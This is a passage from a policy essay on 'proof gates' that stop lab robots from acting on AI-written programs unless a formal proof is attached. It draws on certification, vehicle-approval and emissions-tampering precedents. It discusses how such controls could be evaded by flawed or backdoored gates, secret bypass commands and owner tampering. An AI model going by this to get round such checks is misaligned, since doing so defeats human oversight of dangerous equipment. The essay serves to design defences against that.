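Machine types that share a module also share its faults. If 20 modules serve 1,000 types, a flaw in one module affects 50 types on average, but an authority could at least act on all of them at once. In October 2025 the FCC barred new authorizations for any device that contains a modular transmitter on its security blacklist. A similar decision about a faulty gate would stop new approvals of machines that contain it, but would not affect machines already sold.

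### Verifying the gate and proving the programs

Formal proofs are needed at two points, and different parties supply them. The maker of a gate module has to prove once that the design never releases power without an accepted proof. After that, each program must come with a proof from its supplier, which may be the robot's maker or a researcher's AI system. The authority doesn't need to see these later proofs, because the gate checks them.

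The best-known estimate for the first task comes from seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the central program that controls what all others may do). Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that they had proved its 8,700 lines of C code correct against a formal specification. The kernel took about 2.2 person-years to design and write, and the proof took about 20. Of those 20, 9 went on reusable tools and methods and 11 on seL4 itself. They expected a team repeating the proof for a similar kernel to need about 6 person-years.

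At €150,000 per person-year, 6 person-years cost €900,000, so €1 million for a gate module is not absurd. A gate's software might well be smaller than seL4, since proof checkers can be very short. But the 2009 seL4 proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and some low-level instructions were correct. A gate module would also need tests of its hardware and tamper resistance, which a software proof cannot replace.

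Klein and colleagues reported that the extra effort of proof uncovered 144 defects in the C code, beyond the 16 that testing and early use had already revealed. But one new feature that added less than 5 per cent to the code took about 17 per cent of the original verification effort, so a gate's own software should change as seldom as possible.

AI has greatly reduced the work of writing proofs, although it is hard to say by how much. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Tegmark and colleagues collected 12,504 formal specifications and tested whether ordinary commercial language models could write programs and prove that they met the specifications. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of the problems in Dafny, a language whose tools fill in many proof steps automatically, but on only 27 per cent of those in Lean. On an older set of Dafny problems, the best result had risen from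 68 to 96 per cent in about a year. Newer models would very likely do better on all of these. But most of the problems involve short pieces of code, and a person or an earlier project had already supplied the specification.

Evidence from larger programs is thinner. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) describes a fairly small language model that proved about half of 660 theorems from the seL4 project, roughly twice the success rate of an earlier attempt. The seL4 team had already worked out which theorems to prove, which is a large part of the job. Also in 2026, Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean, reported that a colleague had used a general-purpose AI system to rewrite the compression library zlib in Lean and prove that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. This is impressive because the colleague gave the system little guidance, but compression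 has an unusually clear specification.

None of these results is a measurement of how much work AI saves on a complete project. Nobody appears to have verified two comparable systems, one with AI and one without, and compared the work required. A 90 per cent cut in the work of writing proofs seems possible, and would reduce 6 person-years to about seven person-months. The authority's burden would fall by a smaller proportion, because in the example the module's maker does this work only 20 times, while engineers still have to inspect 1,000 machines for hidden power supplies.

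Cheaper proofs would matter much more to users. A laboratory robot may run several new programs a day, and no laboratory would pay a specialist to write a proof for each. If an AI system can write the proof in a minute, the gate is only an inconvenience. If the AI system usually fails, the laboratory will either limit the robot to a few programs for which the maker has supplied proofs or buy equipment without a gate. The prospects look reasonably good for proving that a program won't overflow a well, because the proof mostly involves adding up doses and errors.

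Neither reduction makes it easier to decide what the specification should say. An expert committee would have to write and maintain a specification for each category of machine, although one specification could cover many types. For example, every liquid handler could use the same rule about overflow, with its own well size and pump error filled in.

### How the UN approves a driverless car

Driverless vehicles provide the best recent evidence on whether approval bodies can deal with complicated software. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle forum adopted rules for fully self-driving vehicles on 24 June 2026. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise one another's approvals under the 1958 agreement, and a closely related global technical regulation is for countries such as the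 United States and China that work under a separate 1998 agreement.

Regulation No. 185 is not yet law. A formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, calls it a draft and gives countries six months to object. If no more than a fifth of them do, it will enter into force around the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave an earlier estimate of about a month after the article appeared.

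A company that wants approval for a driverless taxi will need a *safety management system*, a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks from the first design until the last taxi is scrapped. Auditors inspect this system. The company must also describe the taxi's *operational design domain*, the conditions in which it is meant to drive, such as snow-free city streets at speeds below 50 kilometres an hour.

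Its main document is the *safety case*, a structured argument that the taxi poses no unreasonable risk in those conditions. The top claim might be that the taxi drives at least as safely as a competent and careful person. Narrower claims would support it, such as the claim that the taxi detects pedestrians at night in the rain. Each would come with evidence and an explanation of why that evidence is sufficient. The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads. No single kind is enough, as Gardner explains in *UN automated driving regulation* (2026), and the company must show that its simulator is realistic enough to rely on.

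After approval, the company still has to monitor its taxis in service, report safety problems to the authorities and use what it learns to correct the safety case. Each taxi also carries a recorder for safety data.

The requirements for the driving itself are broad. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) quotes a draft of the global text as requiring that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". The draft contains no numerical performance limits. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's representative, who helped to lead the drafting, told the UN forum that both texts rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

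### Why pass/fail tests were not enough

An assessor can test a headlamp by measuring its light at a few angles, but no list of tests can include everything a driverless taxi may meet, such as a fallen ladder, a police officer waving traffic through a red light, or a child chasing a dog. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), an earlier European Commission rule on driverless vehicles, gives complexity as the reason for requiring a management system, safety documentation and data from use, on top of performance requirements and tests. Under the UN texts, an authority can still demand a demonstration or further tests if it doubts a claim.

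Road testing alone takes too long to show that driverless cars are safe. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that the cars would need to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that their fatality rate is no higher than that of American drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. A major software change might then make much of the evidence obsolete.

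A fixed test also encourages makers to prepare for it. Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation*, give the example of a safety sensor that has to detect a black cylinder. A neural network could learn to recognise the cylinder perfectly and still miss a person. Makers can cheat with ordinary software too, as Volkswagen did when it programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test. Locherer and colleagues suggest that certification authorities might create representative test data and keep it secret from makers.

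Supporters of gates could take encouragement from the UN rules, because regulators from Europe, China, Japan and the United States agreed on a way to assess software much more complicated than any proof checker. A gate is also simpler to assess than a driver. The assessor only has to decide whether the machine stays still when no valid proof arrives, not whether the AI system will behave well.

The less encouraging reading is that regulators accepted an argument because they had no prospect of a proof. The drafters do not appear to have said this, and there is no sign that they considered and rejected requiring a proof. But the task is clearly hard to specify formally. In May 2026 one participant proposed including animals in the definition of other road users, and some experts asked whether a vehicle should then have to respond to insects. According to GlobalAutoRegs' session reports, the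 experts deferred the proposal for further discussion. People writing a safety case can leave such a question to judgement for a while, but a formal specification would need an answer before the car could move.

Both readings seem largely right, and which one matters depends on the machine. The less encouraging reading applies to a taxi that must never hurt anyone, because a gate could enforce only narrow rules such as a speed limit. The encouraging reading applies to a liquid handler, because its specification is simple enough to prove things about, and a safety case could cover the parts that proofs can't, such as the tamper-resistant enclosure and the wiring. Even the encouraging reading is untested, because authorities have not yet granted any approvals under Regulation No. 185.

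The combination would fit awkwardly with American law. A safety case is less specific than the objective standards that US vehicle law requires, and Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly won't copy the UN text into its own rules. A gate standard with a list of false proofs to reject might fit American law better.

### Who would examine the gates

At €1,000 a day, the €90 million in the first example pays for 90,000 days of work. If an assessor works 200 days a year, that is 450 person-years, or 90 people for five years. With modules, the total falls to 125 person-years, or 25 people for five years. About 20 of them would work on the modules and would need to understand proof checkers, secure hardware and how to attack both. The other five could be ordinary machinery engineers with some extra training.

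Even twenty specialists could be hard to hire, because software companies and chip makers want the same people and can usually pay them more. Locherer and colleagues repeat an earlier warning that Europe may not have enough notified bodies for safety components that use AI, though the warning does not come with a count of assessors. The national authority that designates each body also has to be able to judge its competence.

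Medical devices give firmer evidence of what a shortage can do. A stricter European Union regulation, adopted in 2017, required makers to obtain new certificates for devices already on the market. By October 2022 makers had submitted 8,120 applications and the notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates. Applicants commonly waited more than a year. In 2023 the EU postponed the deadlines, in some cases to the end of 2028, because it feared that hospitals would lose essential devices. The notified bodies were only part of the problem, since many makers had applied late or sent incomplete files. A gate rule with a fixed starting date could produce the same queue, and legislators would face the same pressure to postpone the rule.

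Better documents could make each assessment faster. Locherer and colleagues propose an "efficient assurance argument", a safety case that an assessor can check one claim at a time without testing the entire system. It needs precise claims, models the assessor can understand, and tools already trusted elsewhere. They expect large companies to recover the cost of preparing such tools over time, but expect that cost to cause serious problems for small ones. A formal proof is the extreme case of an easily checked argument. If a gate module had a published proof, several authorities could check the same file independently.

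International recognition could concentrate the scarce experts in a few places. Regulation No. 185 has a paragraph on the competence an approval authority must have. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the United Kingdom's representative told Switzerland, in reply to a question, that this paragraph applied only to authorities granting approvals, not those accepting another country's. A small country could therefore admit driverless taxis without employing anyone able to assess them. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes common guidance that officials are drafting so that makers, authorities and inspection bodies apply the rules in the same way.

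### Self-declaration and the FCC's lost confidence

A government short of assessors might let makers declare that their own gates work. The FCC has allowed self-declaration for most digital devices for decades, and its experience gives some idea of the risk. In 1996 it decided that makers did not have to file their declarations with it, because filing would, in its view, add no assurance as long as makers followed the measurement procedures and competent laboratories did the testing.

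In July 2026 the FCC wrote that it could no longer presume either. In the previous year it had removed 28 entities from the equipment authorization system, for improper conduct or for posing unacceptable risks to national security. The total combines both reasons, so it is weak evidence of how often laboratories get measurements wrong. A rule the FCC (2025) adopted the year before also bars certification bodies and laboratories controlled by certain prohibited entities, whatever the quality of their work. The rule also covers tests for self-declared products.

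The FCC now proposes that suppliers register every self-declared device and receive a number for it, which the agency would list publicly. It has asked whether the number should appear on the device, whether the register should include the supplier's documents, and how to list a product, such as the laboratory robot, that combines a certified radio with self-declared electronics. It has also asked whether to require registration only for the kinds of product on its security blacklist.

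With registration, a regulator would know how many types exist and whom to ask about them, although no type would be tested. For a gate rule, the regulator would have a count of N instead of a guess. Registration would also make spot checks possible. If an authority examined 5 per cent of 1,000 registered types at €50,000 each, it would spend €2.5 million, a tenth of the cost of the modular scheme. But a single type with a faulty gate would have a 95 per cent chance of going unexamined. That may be tolerable for radio noise, but not for synthesizers, because an attacker can choose the faulty type.

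## Machines that are changed after approval

An authority approves a design, but the individual machines that can cause harm may change after approval. After two years, a laboratory robot may have a different pump, many software updates and an owner who is impatient with waiting for proofs. Premise 4 requires authorities to keep the gate sound under these conditions.

*Conformity of production* means that newly built machines match the approved type. FCC certification, for instance, covers only units identical to the tested sample, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2015) allows only the variation that mass production normally causes. *In-service conformity* means that machines still meet the requirements after ordinary use. European emissions law provides for checks of this in cars for up to five years or 100,000 kilometres, whichever comes first. A *substantial modification* is a change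 large enough that the law treats whoever makes the change as the maker of a new machine.

Approval bodies have long known that a certificate guarantees little about any one machine. About seventy years ago, the FCC wrote that it assumed "no responsibility" for whether approved equipment would always comply.

### Changes the FCC permits

A maker that alters an approved radio does not always need a new approval. The eCFR's *Changes in certificated equipment* lists three classes of "permissive change". The last column of the table is a guess at the equivalent of each class in a machine with a gate.

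| Class | Change to the radio | What the maker must do | Possible equivalent for a gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Does not worsen the characteristics the maker reported | Nothing to file | A faster main controller, outside the gate |
| II | Worsens them, but within the legal limits | File test results and wait for acknowledgement before selling the changed model | A less accurate pump, with the new error entered in the gate's model |
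| III | New software takes the frequency, type of signal or power beyond what was approved | File test results and wait before loading the software | A new proof checker or a looser specification |

The FCC proposed Class III around the start of 2001, because radios had begun to change frequency or power through software alone. Anyone may still change a transmitter's software without telling the agency if its radio emissions stay the same.

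A gate rule could likewise allow most software changes without a new review. The gate treats every program as untrusted, so the robot's owner could replace the AI system that writes the programs as often as every week without affecting the approval. An equipment rule might therefore avoid most of the repeated reviews in the earlier cost example.

Repairs are more worrying. Suppose a technician replaces the pump, which was accurate to 2 per cent, with one accurate to 3 per cent, and nobody updates the gate's model. As in the earlier example, the gate allows a dose of 46 microlitres on top of 150, because the proof shows that the total can't exceed 199.92 microlitres. With the new pump the total could reach 196 × 1.03 = 201.88, so the well may overflow even though the proof checker worked correctly. The gate could refuse to run with a part it doesn't recognise, but owners would then depend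 on the maker for every spare part.

### A security rule that blocked security updates

In October 2025 the FCC barred permissive changes to equipment on its Covered List, including small changes that normally need no filing. Two months later it added foreign-made drones to the list. Owners could keep their existing drones, but the makers could no longer lawfully send security fixes for them.

The FCC lifted the bar on such updates thirty days after it listed the drones. Its *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) cited the safety and security of drones in use. When the FCC listed foreign-made routers in March, it issued a waiver the same day. *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Extension and Expansion of Waiver* (2026) then extended both waivers until at least 1 January 2029 and broadened them to cover Class II changes, for which makers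 must still file test results. In July the FCC gave robots and power inverters the same relief on the day it listed them.

The drone maker DJI warned the FCC in early January that a blanket ban could make its products and American airspace less safe. An association of vehicle suppliers raised a similar concern about updates that repair defects during a recall. In July 2026 the FCC replied that waivers could cover such cases, and it proposed a permanent exception for software updates that protect consumers. It had also let some router makers substitute hardware parts for a year because of shortages.

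None of this involved a gate, but a regulator would face the same choice if someone found a flaw in a proof checker. It could leave machines running with the known flaw while assessors examined the repair, or let the maker install the repair before anyone outside the firm had examined it.

The gate could immediately accept an update that only makes the specification stricter, without new approval, if the sender attached a proof that the new rule implies the old one. For example, a limit of 180 microlitres implies a limit of 200. The new rule would then permit nothing that the old one forbade. A looser specification would still need approval. So would a new checker, since nobody could rely on a faulty checker to judge its own replacement.

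The FCC has also asked whether approvals, which now last indefinitely, should expire after ten years, and whether expiry should stop only sales or also use. A limit on use would eventually remove old gates from service, but it would also give owners of working ten-year-old robots a strong reason to bypass them.

### Updates to cars and modifications to machinery

UN Regulation No. 156 (UNECE, *Reglamento n.o 156 de las Naciones Unidas*, 2021) covers vehicles that accept software updates, including cars, lorries, trailers and tractors. The maker needs a certificate for its *software update management system*, meaning its procedures for preparing, testing and recording updates. The certificate lasts at most three years. The maker must also assess whether each update affects an approved system, adds a function the vehicle lacked at approval, or makes the old test results inapplicable.

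If an update makes a car brake later for pedestrians, the maker should conclude that it affects the braking approval, apply to extend that approval, and change the software identification number linked to it. An inspector can read that number through the car's diagnostic port, and the maker must protect it against unauthorised changes. If an update only redraws the dashboard map, the maker records the update and sends it out.

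This system lets makers update millions of cars without an assessor reading every change. But the maker decides whether a change matters, so the system offers limited protection against a maker that wants to hide something. The authority may check at any time that the maker still complies, and it can withdraw the certificate.

National governments seem less willing to rely on each other's audits of a firm than on each other's tests of a part such as a headlamp. At a UN session in September 2025, several delegations opposed automatic mutual recognition of management-system certificates, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, called for common laws on updates that affect the approval of vehicles already registered, because such updates can also affect a car's permission to be on the road. The details were evidently still unsettled when a more recent question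 about the amended regulation, in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, raised the issue of which identification numbers these updates require.

Under the EU's Machinery Regulation, a physical or digital change that the maker did not plan is a substantial modification if it creates a hazard or increases a risk, and if this requires certain kinds of new protective measures, such as a guard that requires changes to the safety controls. A firm that makes a substantial modification takes on the maker's duties and must assess the machine's conformity again, but a private person who modifies a machine for their own use is exempt.

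A laboratory that removed a gate from its robot would presumably have made a substantial modification. The definition fits awkwardly, though, because it covers changes that make new protection necessary, whereas this change removes protection. A gate law would do better to prohibit removal directly. The present rule also depends on the laboratory to recognise and report the modification. Otherwise, an authority may learn of it only if an inspector visits or somebody gets hurt.

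### How Volkswagen passed the test

By September 2015 Volkswagen had sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test. About half a million were in the United States, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' summary *Illegal Tampering by Diesel Pickup Owners Is Worsening Pollution*. The software let the emissions controls work fully during a test but reduced their effect on the road, where the cars gave off far more nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Authorities in Europe and the United States had approved the cars' emissions before sale.

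Outsiders found the problem partly by accident. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, wanted to show European regulators that diesels could be clean under strict American rules. It commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to drive three diesel cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. One of the two Volkswagens emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, and the other emitted 5 to 20 times the permitted amount. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit.

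The engineers published their results in 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled the cars, but California's regulators tested repaired ones and found that emissions were still too high. The California and federal authorities then refused to approve the 2016 models until Volkswagen explained the high emissions, and in September 2015 the company admitted that it had cheated. Approval before sale had failed to detect the cheating, but the power to withhold it from new models gave regulators a strong way to end the cheating.

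Road tests of a very small sample of cars were enough to expose Volkswagen because every car of a type ran the same software, which raised emissions in most ordinary driving. Similar tests would be a weak defence against a deliberate flaw in a gate, because a dishonest maker could hide it much better. If the gate opened without a proof only when it received one secret command, engineers could watch a thousand robots for a year and see nothing unusual.

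European law had prohibited such software since 2007, so the main changes concerned detection and punishment. From September 2017, new types of car had to pass an emissions test on public roads, which the European Commission had begun preparing before the scandal. Makers also had to tell authorities about software that alters the emissions controls in particular conditions. A 2018 law required each member state to test at least one vehicle for every 40,000 newly registered there the year before, with a minimum of five tests. The Commission gained the power to test vehicles itself, order recalls across the EU and fine makers up to €30,000 per vehicle.

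Those sampling rates suit a mass market. A country that registers 2.8 million vehicles a year has to test 70 of them. Under the same rule, a country might test five DNA synthesizers a year. That would be a reasonable share of a small market, but the country would still have to find the machines.

### Would a proof gate have stopped Volkswagen?

A gate could have blocked Volkswagen's software if the gate's specification had covered driving outside the laboratory. A specification that required low emissions only during the official test would not have stopped the software, which met that requirement.

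One possible rule would limit nitrogen oxides on every normal journey. To prove that, the maker would need a reliable model of combustion and exhaust chemistry at every speed and temperature, which would be very difficult to build. In 2017 the computer scientist Pedro D'Argenio and colleagues proposed a more practical kind of rule, which compares a program's behaviour on similar inputs. Let T be the official test drive, X another drive and N the emissions per kilometre. The rule might be:

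if |speed in X − speed in T| ≤ 10 km/h at every moment, then |N(X) − N(T)| ≤ 20 mg/km.

With these invented limits, a car that emits 70 milligrams per kilometre in the test may emit at most 90 on a similar drive, so a car that emits ten times as much breaks the rule. The maker could avoid most of the chemistry by comparing the instructions the software sends to the emissions controls instead of the emissions. Volkswagen's program would then have had no valid proof that it obeyed the rule. But the rule does not cover drives very different from the test, such as a fast motorway journey.

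A formal specification would also have had to include the exceptions. EU law allowed makers to reduce emissions control when this was necessary to protect the engine, and makers and authorities argued for years about what that meant. In December 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that preventing ordinary wear was not a sufficient reason. To write the specification, legislators would have had to settle this before the cars went on sale, which would have been useful but probably slow.

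The larger difficulty is that Volkswagen would have built or bought the gate. A firm willing to deceive a test laboratory might also have put a flaw in the gate or supplied a false model of the engine. A separately approved module from another company would make this harder, because the firm would need that company's help or a way around its product. The integration check would then have to cover deliberate deception as well as mistakes.

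### Diesel pickups in the United States

Owners can also alter a machine so that it no longer matches what was approved. In the largest study of the practice, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that owners or garages had removed the emissions controls from more than 550,000 large diesel pickup trucks in about a decade, or about 15 per cent of the trucks originally certified with such controls (EPA 2020). According to DieselNet, the study was apparently the first anywhere to measure the scale of tampering with vehicle emissions systems.

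The EPA based its total on about five years of civil investigations into tampering between 2009 and 2020, not on a random sample of trucks. The Day's *550,000 pickups are cheating on diesel emissions* lists the evidence as sales records for the illegal devices, inspections of premises and interviews. The EPA warns that the total is not an estimate of how common tampering is, because it covers only cases the agency had investigated. It therefore leaves out sellers the agency had never identified.

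The true rate may be much higher. In a podcast (EPA, 2023), one enforcement official estimated that it could be as high as 40 per cent of all diesel trucks once other vehicles, partial tampering and unidentified sellers are included. That is one person's upper estimate with no published method, so it deserves much less weight than the 15 per cent figure. No newer national count is known.

The agency expected the tampered trucks to emit more than 570,000 tons of extra nitrogen oxides over their lifetimes, or about one ton each. The Society of Environmental Journalists reported that the excess equalled the emissions of nine million additional trucks, or roughly 16 for each truck tampered with.

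Owners used the devices for reasons such as better mileage, more power and a different look, according to The Day. Retailers sold them openly online, partly because enforcement agencies lacked the resources to pursue sellers. The EPA responded by making the sale of such devices a national enforcement priority, which makes sense because one seller may supply thousands of owners.

Tampering was much rarer in California. *Takeaways from America's Diesel Pickup Pollution Disaster* (Komanoff, 2020) draws on the agency's data for rates of 27 per 1,000 pickups in California and 158 per 1,000 in the other 49 states. New Jersey had the next lowest rate, at 91. California has required regular emissions inspections of diesel pickups since 2010, which probably explains some of the difference. But it also has stricter rules on replacement parts, and the figures are based on investigated sales, so they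 could miss devices from other sellers.

American diesel trucks already contain something like a crude gate. If the tank of exhaust-cleaning fluid is empty, or a sensor wrongly reports a fault, the engine may lose most of its power. Farmers and hauliers complained that this stranded them, and in August 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency urged engine makers to reprogram existing vehicles to give drivers much more time before the engine loses power. Regulators might face similar pressure over a gate that stopped a harvest or an experiment because a valid proof arrived late.

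### Sealed recorders in European lorries

A *tachograph* records how long a lorry driver has been at the wheel. EU law limits driving time to prevent fatigue, so the device can cost a haulier money when a driver has to stop before finishing a delivery. Digital tachographs have been compulsory in new lorries since 2006. They resemble a gate more than an exhaust filter does, because they contain secure electronics evaluated under a formal security standard and their connections carry seals. Approved workshops must inspect them at least every two years.

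These precautions did not end the tampering. The EU introduced a "smart" tachograph in 2019 and a second version in 2023, both partly to make fraud harder. Nobody appears to have published an EU-wide estimate of tampering that uses a method as clear as the American one. Roadside checks often target suspicious lorries, so the share of offenders among those stopped would overstate the rate among all lorries.

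The security researcher Ross Anderson examined figures from 1,060 British convictions of drivers and operators, published in 1998, when tachographs still recorded on paper. About 70 per cent of the offences involved no tampering and instead exploited weak procedures, such as poor checks on who was driving. Convictions show only what inspectors could prove, so clever tampering may be underrepresented. Still, a laboratory could get around even a perfect gate in a similar way, by falsely declaring that a bottle contains water.

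Roadside inspections can be very rare. EU law requires each member state to check at least 3 per cent of drivers' working days, and at least 30 per cent of the days checked must be checked at the roadside. For a driver who works 220 days a year, the roadside minimum is about two days a year (220 × 0.03 × 0.3). One stop can cover about 40 working days, because drivers must carry records for the previous 56 days. A country that did only the minimum could therefore stop the average driver about once in 20 years. Many countries do more, and officials also check records at firms' premises.

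The smart tachograph tries to address changes made after approval by letting an officer's equipment read a short message from a passing lorry, including signs of a fault or a security breach. The message cannot by itself lead to a fine, but it helps the officer decide which lorry to stop. A synthesizer that had to contact a regulator before each run could provide a similar warning, although an owner who had disabled its gate entirely would have no reason to keep it connected.

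### When tampering pays

Diesel pickups and tachographs have two things in common: the required device costs the owner money, and an inspector seldom looks at it. An owner who thinks only about money will tamper if

G > p × F,

where G is the yearly gain from tampering, p is the yearly chance of detection and F is the penalty. If a gate's delays cost a laboratory €3,000 a year and inspectors would catch it once in 20 years on average, the penalty has to exceed €60,000 to deter it. If the chance of detection is one in two, €6,000 is enough.

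Most people do not follow this formula. By the American agency's figure, about 85 per cent of the pickups were not known to have had their emissions controls fully removed, although many of their owners would presumably have saved fuel or gained power by doing so. Laboratories also have reputations and research grants to lose. But the formula suggests that making proofs quick and reliable would improve compliance as much as stronger seals would, because it reduces G.

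Tampering at the American rates would noticeably weaken an equipment rule. In the earlier illustration, coverage levelled off at 63 per cent. If owners disabled 15 per cent of the gates, coverage would fall to about 54 per cent, and if they disabled 40 per cent, to about 38 per cent. An estimate of coverage that leaves out tampering is therefore probably too high, though these figures are not forecasts for laboratory robots, whose owners have different reasons to comply.

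Regulators could act against sellers before tampering spreads. In July 2026 the FCC proposed restricting advertisements that promote a user's ability to operate an approved radio outside its approved limits. It asked whether it has the authority to do this and whether the proposal is compatible with freedom of speech. Even a lawful restriction would do little to stop people from sharing instructions for free.

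An AI system that can reach the robot only through a network cannot open the robot's case, so a sealed gate with a secure update process could stop the system even if a technician could break the seals in an afternoon. But the gate cannot stop the system if a technician has already removed it to save time.

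## Machines that never go through approval

Premise 5 is that machines that never had a gate are too few or too weak to defeat the purpose of an approval rule. Traders sell some of these machines without the approval the law requires. People build others for their own use, and existing approval laws often do not regulate those.

### Goods on sale without approval

In December 2017 the European Commission announced that 58 per cent of the electronics, 40 per cent of the protective equipment and 32 per cent of the toys that inspectors examined broke EU rules on safety or consumer information. The figures include faults in labels and instructions as well as physical dangers, and the announcement gave no sample sizes.

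Such figures also tend to overstate the average failure rate, because inspectors go where they expect trouble. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 models of a product on the market are illegal. Inspectors examine only the 150 models with warning signs, such as a very low price, and find that 80 are illegal. They will report a failure rate of 53 per cent, although the true rate is 10 per cent.

Test purchases online have much the same bias. In 2020 BEUC, the European consumer organisation, reported that six consumer groups had bought 250 products from online marketplaces and that 66 per cent failed EU safety tests. The groups concentrated on types of product they had reason to suspect, such as chargers and smoke alarms. In 2024 Toy Industries of Europe, a trade association, bought just over 100 toys from third-party sellers on marketplaces and found that 80 per cent broke safety rules, but its members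 compete with those sellers. No EU-wide estimate from a random sample is known.

Customs officers can examine only a tiny fraction of what arrives. The European Commission counted about 4.6 billion parcels worth €150 or less entering the EU in 2024, about twice as many as the year before. If officers opened one in every 10,000, they would examine 460,000 a year, and a seller who posted a single ungated machine would still have a 99.99 per cent chance of getting it through.

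Most of these parcels have little to do with premise 5. A liquid handler costs far more than €150, and a university's purchasing department would probably ask for its approval papers. The parcel trade matters more for small drones and for the motors and controllers used in self-built machines. With larger equipment, much would depend on what buyers want. Hardly anyone wants an unsafe charger, but a laboratory that finds proofs a nuisance might look for a robot without a gate.

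### Making online marketplaces responsible

Regulators can also act against sellers. Before 1968 the FCC could stop people from using illegal radio equipment but could not stop anyone from selling it, and many users had assumed their equipment was legal. In 1968 Congress extended the agency's authority to cover manufacture, import and sale. In its July 2026 order, the FCC applied the same reasoning to online marketplaces, citing a figure that over 70 per cent of consumer electronics sales are made online.

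Under the order, a marketplace is marketing a device if it lists the device and also, for example, stores it, processes the order or handles the payment, even when another firm owns the device. A delivery company that only carries the parcel is not covered. The marketplace must also show a certified device's FCC identification number on the page where the customer buys it. If the marketplace sells the device itself or handles it in a warehouse, the number must be the correct one for that device. If it never handles the device, it only has to check that the number exists in the FCC's database and make the seller certify that it is accurate. The marketing rule takes effect 180 days after the order's official publication and the display rule 270 days after, so neither can apply before 2027.

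The FCC estimates that this will cost at most $300 million once and less than $40 million a year. It assumed that 1,500 marketplaces would each spend about $191,000 on software, legal review and training, for a one-off total of $287 million, and that about 426,000 sellers would each spend ten minutes on each of ten listings a year. The FCC deliberately chose a high number of marketplaces by multiplying the 15 largest by 100, and its yearly estimate ignores the exemptions. But it treats the marketplaces' own running costs as negligible because it expects software to do the checking. That could be optimistic if staff have to investigate numbers that don't match the product.

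Retailers objected that a marketplace does not sell a product it never owns, and that no platform can confidently assess millions of products. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, pointed out that a platform can confirm that a number exists but cannot reliably tell on a large scale whether it belongs to the listed product. Several groups wanted marketplaces to be liable only for violations they knew about.

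The FCC replied that the retailers' own members had removed three million illegal listings in six months during a voluntary campaign, so they were evidently able to check. By July the campaign had led to the removal of over 4 million devices, according to an FCC press release (2026). This answers the objection only in part, because a count of removals doesn't show how many illegal listings the platforms missed. The FCC accepted that matching numbers to products is difficult, and therefore asks less of marketplaces that never handle the goods. It refused to limit liability to marketplaces that knew a listing was illegal, but said it was unlikely to punish one that had taken reasonable care.

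A gate rule could use the same method, with an approval number for each type of robot. A dishonest seller could copy the number of an approved robot, and a marketplace that never saw the machine might not notice. The exemptions would also matter more than they do for radios. Small sellers do not have to supply numbers for goods that the marketplace never handles. Under a threshold taken from a consumer law, a seller is small unless it makes at least 200 sales of new goods a year, worth $5,000 or more in total, so a dealer who sold 20 DNA synthesizers a year would count as small. Used devices are exempt too, and eBay told the FCC that 40 per cent of its sales involve used and refurbished goods. Selling a new device without the required authorization remains illegal even when the seller is exempt from supplying a number, but a missing number would no longer show that the sale was illegal.

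### What counts as self-built

A *self-built device* is a machine that its user builds from parts or a kit and does not offer for sale. This definition clearly covers a pipetting rig that a student builds for her own bench, but it is less clear in four other cases.

The first such machine is one built from a kit. Someone who assembles a laboratory robot from a kit has built it, but the seller supplied nearly everything. A gate law should therefore cover the kit even though it classes the finished robot as self-built, or makers could avoid approval by leaving the final assembly to the customer. Distinguishing a kit from an ordinary collection of parts is hard. In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the US Supreme Court held that federal gun law can cover some kits, relying partly on how little time and skill a buyer needed to finish one. Syracuse Law Review's *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s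 New Battleground Against Ghost Guns* compares that case with the newer laws on 3D printers. A gate law could use a similar test, for example by covering any kit an ordinary buyer could finish in a day.

A user might buy an approved arm, an approved gate module and a camera, and bolt them together. No one has assessed the assembled machine, although each part has passed an assessment, and a second power supply could let the arm move without the gate. The machine is self-built and needs the same integration check as any other.

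A modified product is usually not self-built, because somebody else made it and an authority approved its type. But an owner who replaces the controller, the motors and the gate and keeps only the frame is better described as having made a new machine. The law would have to draw a line between those cases.

The fourth case is a production machine that a company designs and builds for its own factory. It fits the definition of "self-built" exactly, even if the company has hundreds of engineers and builds thousands of copies. Any exemption for self-built machines would therefore need a limit on numbers or purpose.

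### How existing laws treat builders

Under US radio law, a home-built device needs no authorization if its builder does not market it, does not construct it from a kit, and builds no more than five for personal use, according to the eCFR's *Home-built devices*. Because individual builders may not have the instruments to measure emissions, they must use good engineering practice to meet the technical standards as far as practicable, according to FindLaw's *Home-built devices*. They must also stop using a device that causes harmful interference if the FCC tells them to.

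This is a sensible compromise for radio noise, because five noisy devices will at worst disturb a few neighbours, who can complain. But an attacker might need fewer than five home-made DNA synthesizers, and nobody nearby would notice them. Any complaint would also come too late to prevent the harm.

A neighbouring provision in GPO's *Home-built devices* (2013) sets stricter rules for kits for devices that feed a signal to a television. The seller must supply the parts that make the finished device comply and, for authorization, must have at least two kits assembled exactly according to the instructions. An assessor could test a robot kit in the same way.

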